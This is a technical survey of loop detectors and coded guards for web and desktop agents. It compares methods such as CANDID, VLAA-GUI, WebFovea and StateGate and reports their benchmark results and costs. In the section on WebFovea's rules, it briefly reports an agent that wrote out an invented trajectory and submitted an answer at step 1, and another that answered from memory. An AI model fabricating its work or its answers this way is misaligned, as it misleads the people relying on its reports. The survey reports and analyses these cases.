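Once a web agent starts repeating an action, it often continues until it runs out of steps. Many developers therefore add a loop detector, which checks the agent's recent actions for repetition and triggers a response. Detecting a loop is usually easier than getting the agent to do something more useful.

### How a loop detector works

When the agent keeps clicking the switch between monthly and annual prices, at (700, 420), then (702, 421), then (698, 419), a detector has to treat the clicks as the same action. It also has to establish that they achieved nothing, and avoid flagging the earlier scrolling as repetition.

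*CANDID* (Lee and Choi, 2026) describes a detector for desktop agents that first reduces each action to a signature, a short description without irrelevant detail. The signature contains the type of action, the coordinates of any target, and the command in a standard format.

The detector then compares the new signature with recent ones. CANDID checks the previous five actions and flags a click if at least two of them were clicks within 80 pixels of it, so it would flag the third click on the switch. Typing and key presses must match exactly, because entering "Boston" and entering "Berlin" are different actions. For scrolls and waits, two recent actions of the same type are enough, whatever their length or direction.

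A coordinate tolerance can also cause mistakes, since 80 pixels may cover several menu items. The tolerance showed no benefit in a test with Qwen3-VL-8B, a small open-weight model, where the agent solved 34.8% of tasks with a tolerance of 80 and 36.9% with a tolerance of zero. Lee and Choi think the difference may be chance, because the agent scored about the same with tolerances of 40 and 120 as with 80.

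The detector also has to check whether each action had any effect, so WebFovea's harness records the page's address, title, number of elements, text length, scroll position and keyboard focus before and after it. Han chose this over comparing screenshots because a ticking clock would change the pixels even if the action did nothing. At first, the record covered only the main page, so when a click worked inside an embedded frame, the harness reported no change. It also missed cases where one tooltip replaced another of the same length. Han added a separate check for each problem.

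*DeLoop* (2026), which studies agents that call tools, builds the result into its definition of a loop. Let κ be a function that standardises the format of an action aₜ, and let uₜ be the result the action returned. Step t is a repeat if

(κ(aₜ), uₜ) = (κ(aᵢ), uᵢ) for some earlier step i.

In one example, an agent had to count groups of servers on a grid. It ran the same search three times without marking the server it had found, so the search kept returning that server. If the search had returned a new server each time, it would not have counted as repetition. The detector compares results across the whole run, so the repeats can be far apart. But on a live website, a clock or advertisement could prevent two results from ever matching exactly.

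Finally, CANDID's detector checks whether the latest actions end in a cycle, a repeated pattern of two to four steps, such as clicking "Plans", going back, clicking "Plans" and going back.

Some loops look like progress. *Does The Way You Plan Matter?* (2026) describes a WebArena agent that had to reduce a product's price by 10%. The agent entered the correct price, but instead of saving it, it kept reducing the price further until step 30. A detector that requires an unchanged page would have missed this loop because the page changed each time.

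### VLAA-GUI's two counters

Han, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Stop, Recover, and Search*, present VLAA-GUI, a system for operating desktops. (The first author is Qijun Han. WebFovea is the work of Jiangang Han.) The system's loop breaker uses two counters. With oₜ as the screen just before action aₜ, they are

nᵃ = the number of steps i in {t−1, t} where aᵢ = aₜ and oᵢ₊₁ ≈ oᵢ

nᵒ = the number of steps i in {t−2, t−1, t} where oᵢ ≈ oₜ

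The action counter, nᵃ, reaches its threshold of 2 when the agent has taken the same action twice in a row without changing the screen. The agent must then interact in a different way, for example with a keyboard shortcut instead of a menu. The screen counter, nᵒ, reaches its threshold of 3 when the agent has seen the same screen three times in a row. The agent must then change its whole strategy, for example by editing a file with code.

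The table applies both counters to an invented attempt on the pricing website. Each letter stands for a different screen.

| Step | Action | Screen before and after | nᵃ | nᵒ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open the pricing page | A → B | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | Scroll down | B → C | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | Scroll down | C → D | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | Scroll down | D → E | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Click the annual switch | E → E | 1 | 1 |
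| 6 | Click the annual switch | E → E | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | Click the annual switch | E → E | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | Press the space bar on the switch | E → E | 1 | 3 |
| 9 | Click a link to annual prices | E → F | 0 | 3 |
| 10 | Scroll down | F → G | 0 | 1 |

The three scrolls in steps 2 to 4 are legitimate repetition. Each one moves the page, so neither counter rises. The clicks in steps 5 to 7 are a real loop, which the action counter detects at step 6 and the screen counter at step 7. In step 9 the agent finds a link that works, but the screen counter is still 3 because the formula uses the screen from before the action. Applied literally, the rule would require the agent to change strategy just after it had found a good one.

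With a threshold of 2, the action counter would also flag an agent that waits twice for a slow page. The screen counter cannot detect an agent going back and forth between two pages, since at most two of any three consecutive screens match. VLAA-GUI relies on a separate model to detect such patterns. Han and colleagues set the thresholds by hand and did not test other values.

### Responses, from mildest to strictest

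After detecting a loop, the harness can respond with more or less force.

| Response | What the software can guarantee | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Warning note | The next prompt contains the warning | WebFovea's "no detectable change" notes |
| Compulsory reflection | A model writes an assessment or a plan before the next action | VLAA-GUI's separate model |
| Exclusion of the repeated action | The action does not run at this step | CANDID's filter, with an exception described below |
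| Per-action budget | The action runs no more than a fixed number of times | WebFovea's limit of two page reloads |
| Ending the task | The agent takes no further actions | The repeat limit used with the WebArena agent |

None of these methods guarantees a better plan. Code can block the repeated click or require a call to a planning model, but the new plan may just reword the old one. To improve the plan, the model has to work out why the click failed, and the detector's counters don't record the reason.

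Developers can try to improve reflection through training. *HyMobileAgent* (2026) describes a phone agent that writes down the result it expects from each action so that it can compare this with the next screen. The agent's developers also trained the model on structured reflections about loops, so that it would not rely on the prompt alone to escape them.

### What agents do after a warning

Accurate warnings can fail completely, as they did in Han's ten looping tasks. Each warning identified the element under the pointer and whether it was clickable. The agent used 400 steps in total both with and without the warnings, which is what it would use if every task ran to a 40-step limit.

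The same agent did act on some notes. It abandoned a successful click inside an embedded frame after the harness wrongly reported that the click had changed nothing. So when it looped, the agent may have taken the notes into account but had no better action to try.

Lee and Choi measured the response to warnings more directly. They built a text-only version of VLAA-GUI's loop breaker for Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open-weight model. Before each action, a separate call to the same model inspected the recent steps. If it found a loop, the harness added a note to the next prompt, listing actions to avoid and requiring the agent to change its approach.

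The agent repeated the same action after 61.5% of these warnings, and 92.8% of the cases ended in failure. Some warnings were not much help. For example, after one agent had repeatedly tried to turn on a switch, the reflection only restated the instruction to turn it on.

Lee and Choi do not report how often the agent would have repeated the action without a warning, so these figures have no baseline. An agent that gets into a loop is also more likely to be on a hard task that it would fail anyway. The warnings may have helped slightly. On OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks on a Linux desktop, the success rate rose from 35.3% to 37.0%, a gain of about six of the 361 tasks.

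Obedience also depends on the setting, as the gap between Zhao and colleagues' two environments showed.

### A warning followed by compulsory replanning

*Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (Favreau, Lo and colleagues, 2026) tests a detector that can force a new plan. Its phone agent, Minitap, plans and chooses actions in separate model calls. When the detector first finds a repeated action, an action without effect or a short cycle, it adds a warning and its evidence to the prompt. If it finds another of these before the agent reaches a new screen, it marks the current subgoal as failed, which forces the planner to run again.

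With Gemini 3.1 Pro choosing the actions and the detector on, Minitap solved 79.4% of 90 AndroidWorld tasks, averaged over two attempts at each. Without the detector, it solved 80.0%. The 95% interval for the detector's effect runs from a loss of 6.1 points to a gain of 5.0, so it may have had a modest effect in either direction.

The detector had few chances to help, because it triggered only 43 times in 232 runs, and in only 22 of those runs. Minitap's prompt also contains a written rule to change strategy after repeated failures, and Favreau and colleagues kept that rule when they switched the detector off. They therefore estimated what the detector adds to the written rule, and found no measurable benefit for this agent.

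Repetition had been a bigger problem in a simpler version that used one model and none of Minitap's extra mechanisms, where it accounted for 20 of 105 failures. Splitting the work between several model calls raised the success rate far more than the detector did. Without that split, Minitap solved only 53.3% of the tasks.

### Choosing from other actions

CANDID was designed for models that respond poorly to warnings. Its rules flag useful scrolling as well as loops, so the harness first asks the model to confirm that the agent is stuck. It then has the model propose four next actions and discards any that are invalid, try to finish the task, or match the repeated action. If several remain, the model chooses one. If none remain, the original action goes ahead.

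With the 30B model, the procedure ran at 2,496 of 9,371 steps and changed the agent's action at 1,426 of them. At the other 1,070 (43%), the agent carried out its original action, presumably because no other proposal survived the filter.

The four proposals were all different in 48% of cases and all identical in 8%. But in 84% of cases they were all the same type of action, such as four clicks. The model usually proposed another place to click and less often an entirely different approach.

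Lee and Choi compared several methods on OSWorld with the 30B model and a limit of 50 steps.

| Method | Tasks solved | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|
| No loop control | 35.3% | 5 |
| Text warning about loops | 37.0% | 4 |
| Text warnings about loops and about finishing too early | 35.8% | 3 |
| CANDID | 38.8% | 5 |

CANDID's score can't be credited to the filter alone, because with this model CANDID also prevents the agent from finishing unless every sampled action indicates that the task is complete. The fairest comparison is therefore with the text method that scored 35.8%, since it also addresses early finishing.

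Results for the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B better show the loop filter's own effect, because Lee and Choi left out the check on finishing for that model. Its success rate rose from 32.8% to 34.8%, a gain of about seven tasks. Repeated runs of the same setup typically differed by about one percentage point, so the gain is probably real but small. On WindowsAgentArena, a similar benchmark for Windows, the smaller model solved 18 of 154 tasks with the filter and 16 without it, in a single run of each.

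One of Lee and Choi's examples shows that a different action is not necessarily better. An agent was installing Miniconda, a package of Python software, and pressed Enter several times to page through the licence. The text was moving, so the repetition was probably legitimate, but the model confirmed it as a loop. The filter removed three of the four proposed actions because they were also key presses. The harness carried out the fourth, typing "n" to skip the licence. Answering "no" ends the installation, because Miniconda's installer requires the user to accept the licence.

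### How much of VLAA-GUI's loop breaker is code

According to Han and colleagues' appendix, VLAA-GUI's loop breaker consists mostly of instructions. The rules for its two counters are sentences in the main model's system prompt, so the model itself has to detect that it has repeated an action or returned to the same screen. Han and colleagues describe the loop breaker as mandatory and write that it blacklists repeated actions, which suggests more enforcement than the appendix describes.

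In the remaining part, the harness calls the same model again after every action to review the recent steps and return "KEEP" or "SWITCH". After "SWITCH", the harness includes an order to change approach in the next prompt. The appendix describes no code that would reject the repeated action if the main model proposed it anyway.

Han and colleagues ran OSWorld with and without the loop breaker.

| Model | Step limit | With loop breaker | Without |
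|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 64.13% | 62.70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50 | 71.11% | 69.67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 71.67% | 71.63% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 15 | 43.15% | 49.30% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50 | 63.14% | 58.90% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 68.77% | 66.95% |

With a limit of 100 steps, the loop breaker raised Sonnet 4.6's score by only 0.04 points, equivalent to less than one task. The abstract of the conference version, *Knowing When to STOP, RECOVER, and SEARCH*, nevertheless says that all three main components of the system consistently improve strong models such as Sonnet 4.6.

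The loop breaker reduced the share of steps spent in loops from 4.9% to 2.8% for Gemini 3 Flash, which got into loops more often, and from 3.2% to 2.1% for Sonnet 4.6. Written instructions and a second opinion can therefore reduce repetition in some models. But loops took up only a small part of the step budget even without the loop breaker, so preventing them could save few steps.

With a limit of 15 steps, Gemini 3 Flash completed about 22 fewer tasks with the loop breaker than without it. Han and colleagues attribute the drop to the actions the agent used to change its approach. The rules may also have steered it away from actions that only needed another try.

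The effect was larger on WindowsAgentArena, where Gemini 3 Flash solved 60.4% of tasks in 50 steps with the loop breaker and 52.6% without it. Han and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these comparisons, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

The second opinion also costs money. On a subset of 60 tasks, adding the loop breaker to a basic version of the agent raised average model calls per task from 28 to at least 42. The recorded cost per task rose from about $0.14 to $0.32, although both figures omit some charges.

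### Budgets

After the notes failed, Han limited particular actions in WebFovea's executor. Besides capping text searches and reloads, the executor lets the agent go back at most 15 times per task and call read_text at most five times. The harness can enforce these limits without deciding whether a repetition is useful.

The limit on reloads took effect in five tasks. Two that had been stuck on loading pages recovered, two others took fewer steps, and none did worse.

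Ordinary clicks and scrolls have no budget of their own, only the overall limit of 80 steps, so an agent could still use all 80 clicking an unresponsive switch. Han recommends enforcing budgets in code because written instructions did not stop the repetition, but reports no test of the budgets on the ten looping tasks.

### Stops that end useful work

Ending a task cannot help the agent solve it, but it can leave more time for other tasks. Han's first competition run reached its overall time limit with 21 of 100 tasks unfinished.

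The competition's sample code ended a task after ten scrolls in a row. This stopped Han's agent while it was reading a long table, and would also have stopped it on the pricing page, where the price is eleven scrolls down. Han changed the rule to end a task only if the page had also stopped changing, which fixed two of the three tasks used to test the change.

A repetition rule can still make mistakes even if it requires the page to be unchanged. Han also tried ending tasks after six steps without a page change, but removed the rule because it stopped one task that would otherwise have succeeded and rescued none.

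Shahnovsky and Dror's software stopped a WebArena run after more than three repeats on the same page or three invalid actions in a row. They do not report how many of these stops were wrong. The repeat limit should rarely interrupt sensible retries, because four random failures in a row would be rare even on the unreliable websites that Bai and colleagues built. A slow-loading page is a greater risk, because it stays unchanged after each wait.

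Users of Cursor, a code editor whose AI agent can operate a browser, have complained about similar stops. In *How to disable loop detection?*, a user describes asking the agent in late 2025 to play a browser game. The agent pressed arrow keys and took screenshots to check the results, and Cursor ended the session with an error about "unrecoverable" looping. A reply on the forum explained that the algorithm had flagged this valid behaviour as repetitive and that users could not turn the detection off.

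In another thread, *Too aggressive loop detection*, a user reported that Cursor interrupted an agent that was trying to click a button beyond the edge of the page. A second user complained that the detector also stopped tests that called several different tools. The reply called the detector's behaviour a known issue, especially with the browser. Another user welcomed the interruptions as a chance to give the agent better instructions before it wasted more tokens. These complaints show that false alarms happened in a released product, but not how often.

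The settings for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, are more cautious. According to OpenClaw's *loop detection* page, the software reports a loop and then slows or blocks the next round of tool calls, depending on how serious the loop is. A separate guard can stop the agent just after the harness has summarised a long history, but only if the latest results are byte-for-byte identical. This strict test should rarely stop the agent by mistake, but it would miss a loop on any page that displays the time.

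### Going back to an earlier page

An agent may be stuck because of a mistake it made several steps earlier. For example, if it opened the wrong section of a website, a different click on the current page may not help, and it needs to return to the point where it went wrong.

*Enhancing Web Agents with Explicit Rollback Mechanisms* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a web agent that can return to an earlier page in one operation. After each action, a model assesses the new page and decides whether to continue or go back. To go back, the model chooses an earlier page, and the harness reopens that page's address and removes the later steps from the record of the current path.

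Removing those steps from the history could help if a model repeats an action partly because its history is full of that action. But the steps may be the agent's only record that the route failed, so it could try the same route again unless the harness notes the failure elsewhere.

The researchers compared this method with an agent that had only an ordinary back action and with best-first search, in which a model scores the pages visited so far and the agent continues from the highest-scoring one. Each agent had at most 16 steps per task, and the table gives the average success rate over three runs.

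| Model and benchmark | Ordinary back action | Best-first search | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, Mind2Web-Live | 20.9% | 21.2% | 24.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, WebVoyager | 38.1% | 39.8% | 44.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, Mind2Web-Live | 24.5% | 23.8% | 27.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, WebVoyager | 49.6% | 48.0% | 51.9% |

Rollback had the highest success rate in all four comparisons, beating the ordinary back action by 2 to 6 percentage points. In the last row, scores varied by about 4 points between runs, so the difference there could be chance. With rollback, the agent also jumped between pages less often than with best-first search. On Mind2Web-Live with Llama 3.3, for example, it went back 5.0 times per task, compared with 8.1 switches for best-first search.

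The method helps only when the agent has enough steps. In another test on 100 tasks, all three approaches performed about the same with a limit of eight steps, but the two that could return to earlier pages outperformed the third as the limit rose.

Both models are now old. The study also did not measure repetition, so it is unclear how many of the additional successes came from escaping loops. A model decides whether to go back, and it may fail to detect that it is stuck. A developer could use a loop detector to trigger the rollback instead, but a model would still have to choose the right page and do something different there.

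Reopening an earlier page's address does not undo actions such as sending a message or deleting a record. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that many real actions are difficult or impossible to reverse. Even after harmless steps, the address may not restore everything on the page. For example, if a website does not store the choice of annual prices in the address, the agent will return to monthly prices and have to select annual prices again.

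## Which rules code can check, and what wrong blocks cost

Cursor's loop detector was meant to stop useless actions, but its code looked for repeated ones, so it stopped an agent that was playing a game correctly. Many behavioural rules have a similar gap between what the developer means and what code can check. Before moving a rule out of the prompt, a developer needs to know how large that gap is and how much harm a wrong block would do.

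### Four tests for a rule

*StateGate*, published in November 2026, deals with long jobs that an agent carries out in stages. It proposes four tests for deciding whether code can replace a sentence in the prompt. A rule that fails any of them stays in the prompt.

| Test | Question | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Decidability | Can a program determine whether the agent obeyed? | A matter of taste or a trade-off |
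| Evidence | Does obeying leave a record that a program can read? | A rule about the model's internal reasoning |
| Timing | Does the rule apply across a boundary between stages, where code can check it? | A one-off requirement within a stage |
| Deletion | Does the check preserve the sentence's whole meaning? | A sentence that also supplies background knowledge |

A rule that passes becomes a triple ⟨t, e, s⟩, where t is the time of the check, e is the evidence and s is the form of the check. Suppose an agent must open at least three plan pages before it answers. Then t is the moment it submits an answer, e is the log of visited addresses, and s is a count of at least three.

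The timing test needs adjusting for a browser agent, because a forbidden click can do damage in the middle of a stage. It is more useful to ask whether the harness has the evidence to judge an action before it runs. The deletion test matters mainly to developers who want a shorter prompt, which is one of *StateGate*'s aims. Others can enforce a rule in code and also keep it in the prompt. In *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, Hong, She and colleagues (2026) suggest that keeping the rule in the prompt may help the agent choose a permitted action without first running into an error, but they did not test this.

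The table applies the adjusted tests to five rules.

| Rule | What code can check | What the check misses or gets wrong | Best place |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scrolling | The action's name, or the scroll position before and after | Other ways to move the page, if the check uses names | Code |
| No third identical click | The last two clicks and whether the page changed | Clicks on "Next" or a plus button, unless the rule exempts clicks that work | Code, with a condition |
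| Stay on this site | The domain of each new page | Login pages elsewhere, and data services on the same domain | Mostly code |
| Replan after failure | Some failures, and whether the harness called a planner | Whether the new plan differs in substance | Trigger in code, plan in the prompt |
| Answer only from what was seen | Whether the answer appears in recorded page text | Calculated answers, and values from the wrong row | Prompt, perhaps with a partial check |

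The last rule is harder to code than it looks. Suppose the pricing page lists the team plan at $100 a month and the task asks for the annual cost. The correct answer, $1,200, appears nowhere on the page, so a guard that searches the recorded text would reject it. The same guard would accept the price of a different plan, because it checks only whether a value appeared, not whether it answers the question.

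An experiment in *StateGate* also shows that a check can easily measure the wrong thing. Four setups searched a software package for one hidden vulnerability. One produced 25,232 readable source files but analysed only 19. The StateGate agent produced 178, analysed them all, and was the only one to find the vulnerability. A check that only counted files would have favoured the wrong setup. The experiment had a single target, so it is weak evidence of the method's reliability. *StateGate* also acknowledges that a gate can make an agent open a file and write a report, but cannot make its conclusion correct.

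The paper includes a proof that compliance with coded rules does not depend on prompt length. Compliance is (1 − δ)ᵐ, where δ is the chance that a single check fails and m is the number of checks, so small error rates compound as they do with written rules.

### How many rules pass

Hong and colleagues classified the rules for three agents: an airline's customer service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant. They judged that code could enforce 93 of the 126 rules (74%), 88 of them with simple measures such as checking that a ticket belongs to the user before cancelling it. The remaining 33 rules concerned tone, invented information, the order of steps in a conversation, or common-sense judgement.

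The share would probably be lower for a computer-use agent. An airline's agent has a tool for cancelling tickets, so code can detect when it is about to cancel one. A browser agent would cancel the ticket by clicking, and the executor may receive only coordinates, which don't show what the click will do. Hong and colleagues also reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security. None of the 55 for general-purpose agents set verifiable rules that applied across all tasks.

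Developers can sometimes reword a rule so that code can check it, but the new rule may mean something else. For example, the airline's agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tools until the customer's reply exactly matches the word "compensation", which code can check easily. But a customer who writes "I want something for the four hours I lost" has asked for compensation and would not get it. Hong and colleagues treat such rewording as an engineering decision that weighs the effort of building a check against the remaining risk.

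### How WebFovea divides its rules

In WebFovea, Han put rules in code when the executor could apply them by recognising an action's name or counting calls. Fourteen constraints stayed in the prompt. Some concern evidence, and others require the agent to stay on the site, set any filter the task names through the page's own controls, and finish only while those filters still apply. If the agent has not seen an answer during the session, it must submit an empty one.

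Most of these rules would fail the decidability test. To check the rule on filters, code would have to work out which filters the task requires and find them on any website. The rule about staying on the site is easier to check, and Han gives no reason for leaving it in the prompt.

A tool's design can make a rule unnecessary. The competition's organisers approved find_text on the condition that the agent read its answers from the screenshot. Because find_text returns no text, the agent cannot copy an answer from it. But read_text returns up to 600 characters from the page, so Han needed a written rule that the agent use it only to verify a value it has already read. The executor can cap calls to read_text, but it cannot check whether the model had already read the value.

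Code can also partly enforce the rule that an agent answer only from what it has seen. In one early run, the model wrote an entire invented trajectory in a single reply and submitted an answer at step 1. The harness now keeps only the first thought and action in each reply. An agent can still answer from memory, as an early version did after it met a CAPTCHA.

The evidence that the agent obeyed all fourteen constraints is limited. The final 24-task run showed no violations in how the agent reached each page, but Han reports nothing from that run about filters or answers from memory. The sample is also small. An agent that broke a navigation rule in 12% of tasks would still have about a 5% chance of completing 24 tasks without a violation.

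The organisers reviewed the agent against the competition's rules and deducted no points. Those rules required each action to follow from the current page, barred the agent from using stored answers, and required answers to come from the designated site. They overlap with the fourteen constraints but do not include all of them. An agent that finished with the wrong filter would probably lose the point for a wrong answer, but it would not break the competition's rules. Neither check compared the agent with a version that lacked the constraints, so nobody knows how much the written rules changed its behaviour.

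### Testing a guard on old trajectories

A wrong guard can do more damage than a wrong sentence in the prompt because the agent cannot ignore a guard. When Zhao and colleagues had a model specify a guard on WebShop from failed trajectories alone, the guard blocked actions in 61.4% of successful trajectories. Successful trajectories presumably include many of the same actions as failed ones, such as going back to the search results, and failures alone cannot show which of those actions are harmless.

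Zhao and colleagues therefore gave the model both kinds of trajectory and tested each guard by replay before using it. A program passes each action logged in past attempts to the guard and records which ones the guard would have blocked. This requires no model calls or new visits to the website. A written rule cannot be tested this way, because its effect depends on what the model does after reading it.

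The replay test measures how many failures the guard would have touched and how many useful actions it would have blocked:

cov(g) = |{ f ∈ F : g blocks at least one action in f }| / |F|

eff(g) = |{ a ∈ A⁺ : g blocks a }| / |A⁺|

Here F is the set of failed trajectories, and A⁺ is the set of useful actions, meaning those that changed the observation in successful trajectories or in failed ones with a high enough partial score. To pass, a guard must have coverage cov(g) of at least 30% and block at most 15% of the useful actions and at most 10% of all actions in the successful trajectories. If it fails, the model receives examples of the guard's mistakes and can revise it, for up to three rounds in total.

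Suppose a guard against repeated clicks would have blocked something in 8 of 20 failed attempts, and would also have blocked 12 of 200 useful actions. Its coverage is 40% and its false-block rate is 6%, so it meets both thresholds, but they are fairly lenient. If a task takes 15 useful actions and the guard has a 6% chance of blocking each one, it will block at least one of them in about 60% of tasks, though the agent may still succeed by another route.

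The test was good at catching the worst guards, but some that cause moderate harm still passed. On ScienceWorld trajectories that Zhao and colleagues held out, the rate of catastrophic blocking, the most severe category, was 10.0% among rejected guards and 0.2% among accepted ones. The rates for harmful blocking in general were 23.1% and 6.5%, respectively. In a separate analysis of the acceptance criteria, the test cut the catastrophic rate from 8.7% to zero but the harmful rate only from 26.1% to 18.8%.

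Wrong labels in the logs mostly made the test stricter. When Zhao and colleagues corrupted 30% of the labels, the share of guards that passed fell from 64% to 41%, and the share of harmful guards among those that passed rose from 8.9% to 11.6%. This is reassuring for developers of web agents, whose automated judges sometimes mislabel attempts.

Many rejected guards were useless rather than dangerous. Across 112 specifications, 71% of rejections were of guards that blocked nothing in the failed trajectories. In these cases, the model had described a problem in words but had not written a rule that caught it.

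The replay test can also miss wrong blocks, because it never counts an action that changes nothing as useful. That makes sense for repeated clicks on a dead button, but it means the test would not penalise a guard for blocking a wait that ends before a slow page has loaded. The bigger limitation is that a log doesn't record what the agent would have done after a block, so a guard that passes still needs a trial with a live agent. In such a trial on ScienceWorld, agents scored 50.8 with guards that had passed the replay test and 48.4 with guards that had skipped it. The difference is small, since scores on this benchmark can shift by several points between runs.

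### When rules accumulate

If a developer adds several guards, an action has to pass all of them:

G(h, a) = G₁(h, a) × G₂(h, a) × … × Gₙ(h, a)

The guards' outputs are multiplied, so a single 0 blocks the action. If ten guards each wrongly block a different 1% of useful actions, together they block 10%. Guards that pass the replay test individually can therefore fail it when used together.

Zhao and colleagues tested combinations of up to about 33 rules on ScienceWorld. The agent's original set of rules for a task blocked about 35% of actions. Large sets of compatible rules blocked 45%. Sets whose scopes overlapped blocked 51%, and in 37% of episodes they blocked more than half the actions. Every combination compiled without errors, so a developer would have had no warning of the problem. These figures include justified blocks, so they do not show how many of the additional blocks were mistakes.

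Rules that are each reasonable could together leave an agent stuck on a website. Suppose one rule forbids a second reload, another forbids returning to a page the agent has visited, and another forbids waiting twice in a row. If a page fails to load, the agent may soon have no useful action left. Replaying logs against the whole set of rules each time one is added would reveal some of these conflicts, provided the logs include a page that failed to load.

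### Guards that scored below unguarded agents

Zhao and colleagues also ran two earlier guard systems, AgentSpec and OntoGuard. *OntoGuard* (Liu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) derives rules from expert demonstrations and a database of general knowledge. The comparison included two agents without guards. Act-only chooses actions without writing out its reasoning, and ReAct reasons in text before acting. All the agents used DeepSeek-V4-flash. ALFWorld consists of household tasks and TextCraft of crafting tasks, both in text.

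| Agent | ALFWorld, success | ScienceWorld, score | TextCraft, success | WebShop, score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act-only | 79.9% | 44.3 | 61.7% | 57.6 |
| ReAct | 85.1% | 27.5 | 66.7% | 21.7 |
| AgentSpec | 33.6% | 37.4 | 23.3% | 0.0 |
| OntoGuard | 29.9% | 34.1 | 78.3% | 9.3 |
| MetaAct | 95.5% | 62.1 | 95.0% | 62.1 |

AgentSpec scored below Act-only on all four benchmarks, and OntoGuard scored below it on three. But both scored above ReAct on ScienceWorld, so the result depends partly on which unguarded agent they are compared with.

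AgentSpec scored zero in 100 WebShop episodes, which suggests that its rules blocked an essential step, such as buying the product, or that the setup was faulty. On TextCraft, AgentSpec used 5,400 tokens per episode, compared with 31,900 for Act-only, so many of its episodes probably ended early.

Zhao and colleagues ran these baselines themselves and had an interest in their own system doing well. They also used AgentSpec, which was designed to prevent hazards, for a different purpose. In tests by Wang, Poskitt and Sun, rules that OpenAI's o1 wrote for household agents had a precision of 96% and a recall of 71%, meaning that about 4% of what they flagged was safe and they missed about 29% of hazards.

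OntoGuard did far better in its developers' own tests. Liu and colleagues report a ScienceWorld score of 89.6 with GPT-4, against 36.4 for ReAct. The rules account for only part of that lead, because their agent still averaged 78.7 across the 30 task types without either set of rules. The two studies used different models and differed in other parts of the setup, so neither result shows how OntoGuard would perform for another developer.

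### Whether hard limits hold back capable models

Critics often object that guards prevent a capable model from finding solutions the designers did not anticipate, and Liu and colleagues found some evidence of this. In a task on electrical conductivity, ReAct succeeded in 88% of attempts and OntoGuard in 78%. They think the demonstrations covered only one standard way to wire the circuit, so the guard blocked other valid ways. On a biology task, removing the rules about the order of actions raised the score from 91.6 to 98.5. They call this a "conservative bias" and accept it in return for better results on long tasks.

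Agents may also fail to recover from a block. In *The Verifier Tax*, Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) tested two small open-weight models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on customer service tasks. When a verifier intervened at least once, the agents completed at most 21% of tasks, and almost none in the more complex retail setting. Checking actions also increased token use by a factor of 2.0 to 2.8. But the verifier was the same language model in another role, so it could misjudge an action, and its own calls added to the token use. Interventions are also more likely on tasks that the agent would fail anyway. These results are better evidence about small models checking themselves than about coded limits on strong ones.

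The objection does become stronger as models improve. Wrong blocks reduce the average gain v × d, estimated earlier from the rate of attempted violations (v) and the points gained by blocking them (d). If wrong blocks occur in a share w of episodes and cost c points each time, the gain becomes

v × d − w × c.

With the earlier values (v at 40%, d at 20 points), the gain from the guard would fall from 8 points to 5 if wrong blocks lowered the score by 30 points in 10% of episodes. If a model attempted the violation in only 3% of episodes and wrong blocks stayed as frequent, the same guard would lower the average score by 2.4 points.

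Carefully written guards do not necessarily have this effect. Hong and colleagues compared agents with and without guards while keeping the full policy in the prompt.

| Benchmark and model | Tasks solved without guards | Tasks solved with guards |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench, GPT-4o | 36% | 48% |
| τ²-Bench, GPT-5 | 68% | 70% |
| CAR-bench, GPT-5 | 59% | 72% |
| MedAgentBench, GPT-5 | 59% | 67% |

Success did not fall in any of the four comparisons, but only the gains on CAR-bench and MedAgentBench were statistically significant. GPT-5 completed just one more task out of 50 on τ²-Bench. Hong and colleagues found in the agents' trajectories that a block often kept the agent from finishing with a wrong result, and that the error message helped it find a permitted alternative.

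On τ²-Bench and CAR-bench, those guards enforced policies that the agent was supposed to follow anyway, so a forbidden action was rarely the right one. But a ban on repeated clicks rests on a guess about what will help. A developer can reduce the harm from a wrong guess by making the limit conditional, as Han did by letting the agent keep scrolling while the page was still changing. Explaining the block also helps, since masking combined with a message produced the largest gain in Zhao and colleagues' test.

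The objection is therefore weak against limits that the developer needs for reasons outside the task, such as a competition's ban on search engines, because a more capable model has to obey them too. It is stronger against limits meant to make up for a model's weaknesses. Whenever developers change the model, they should retest these limits by running the new agent with and without them.
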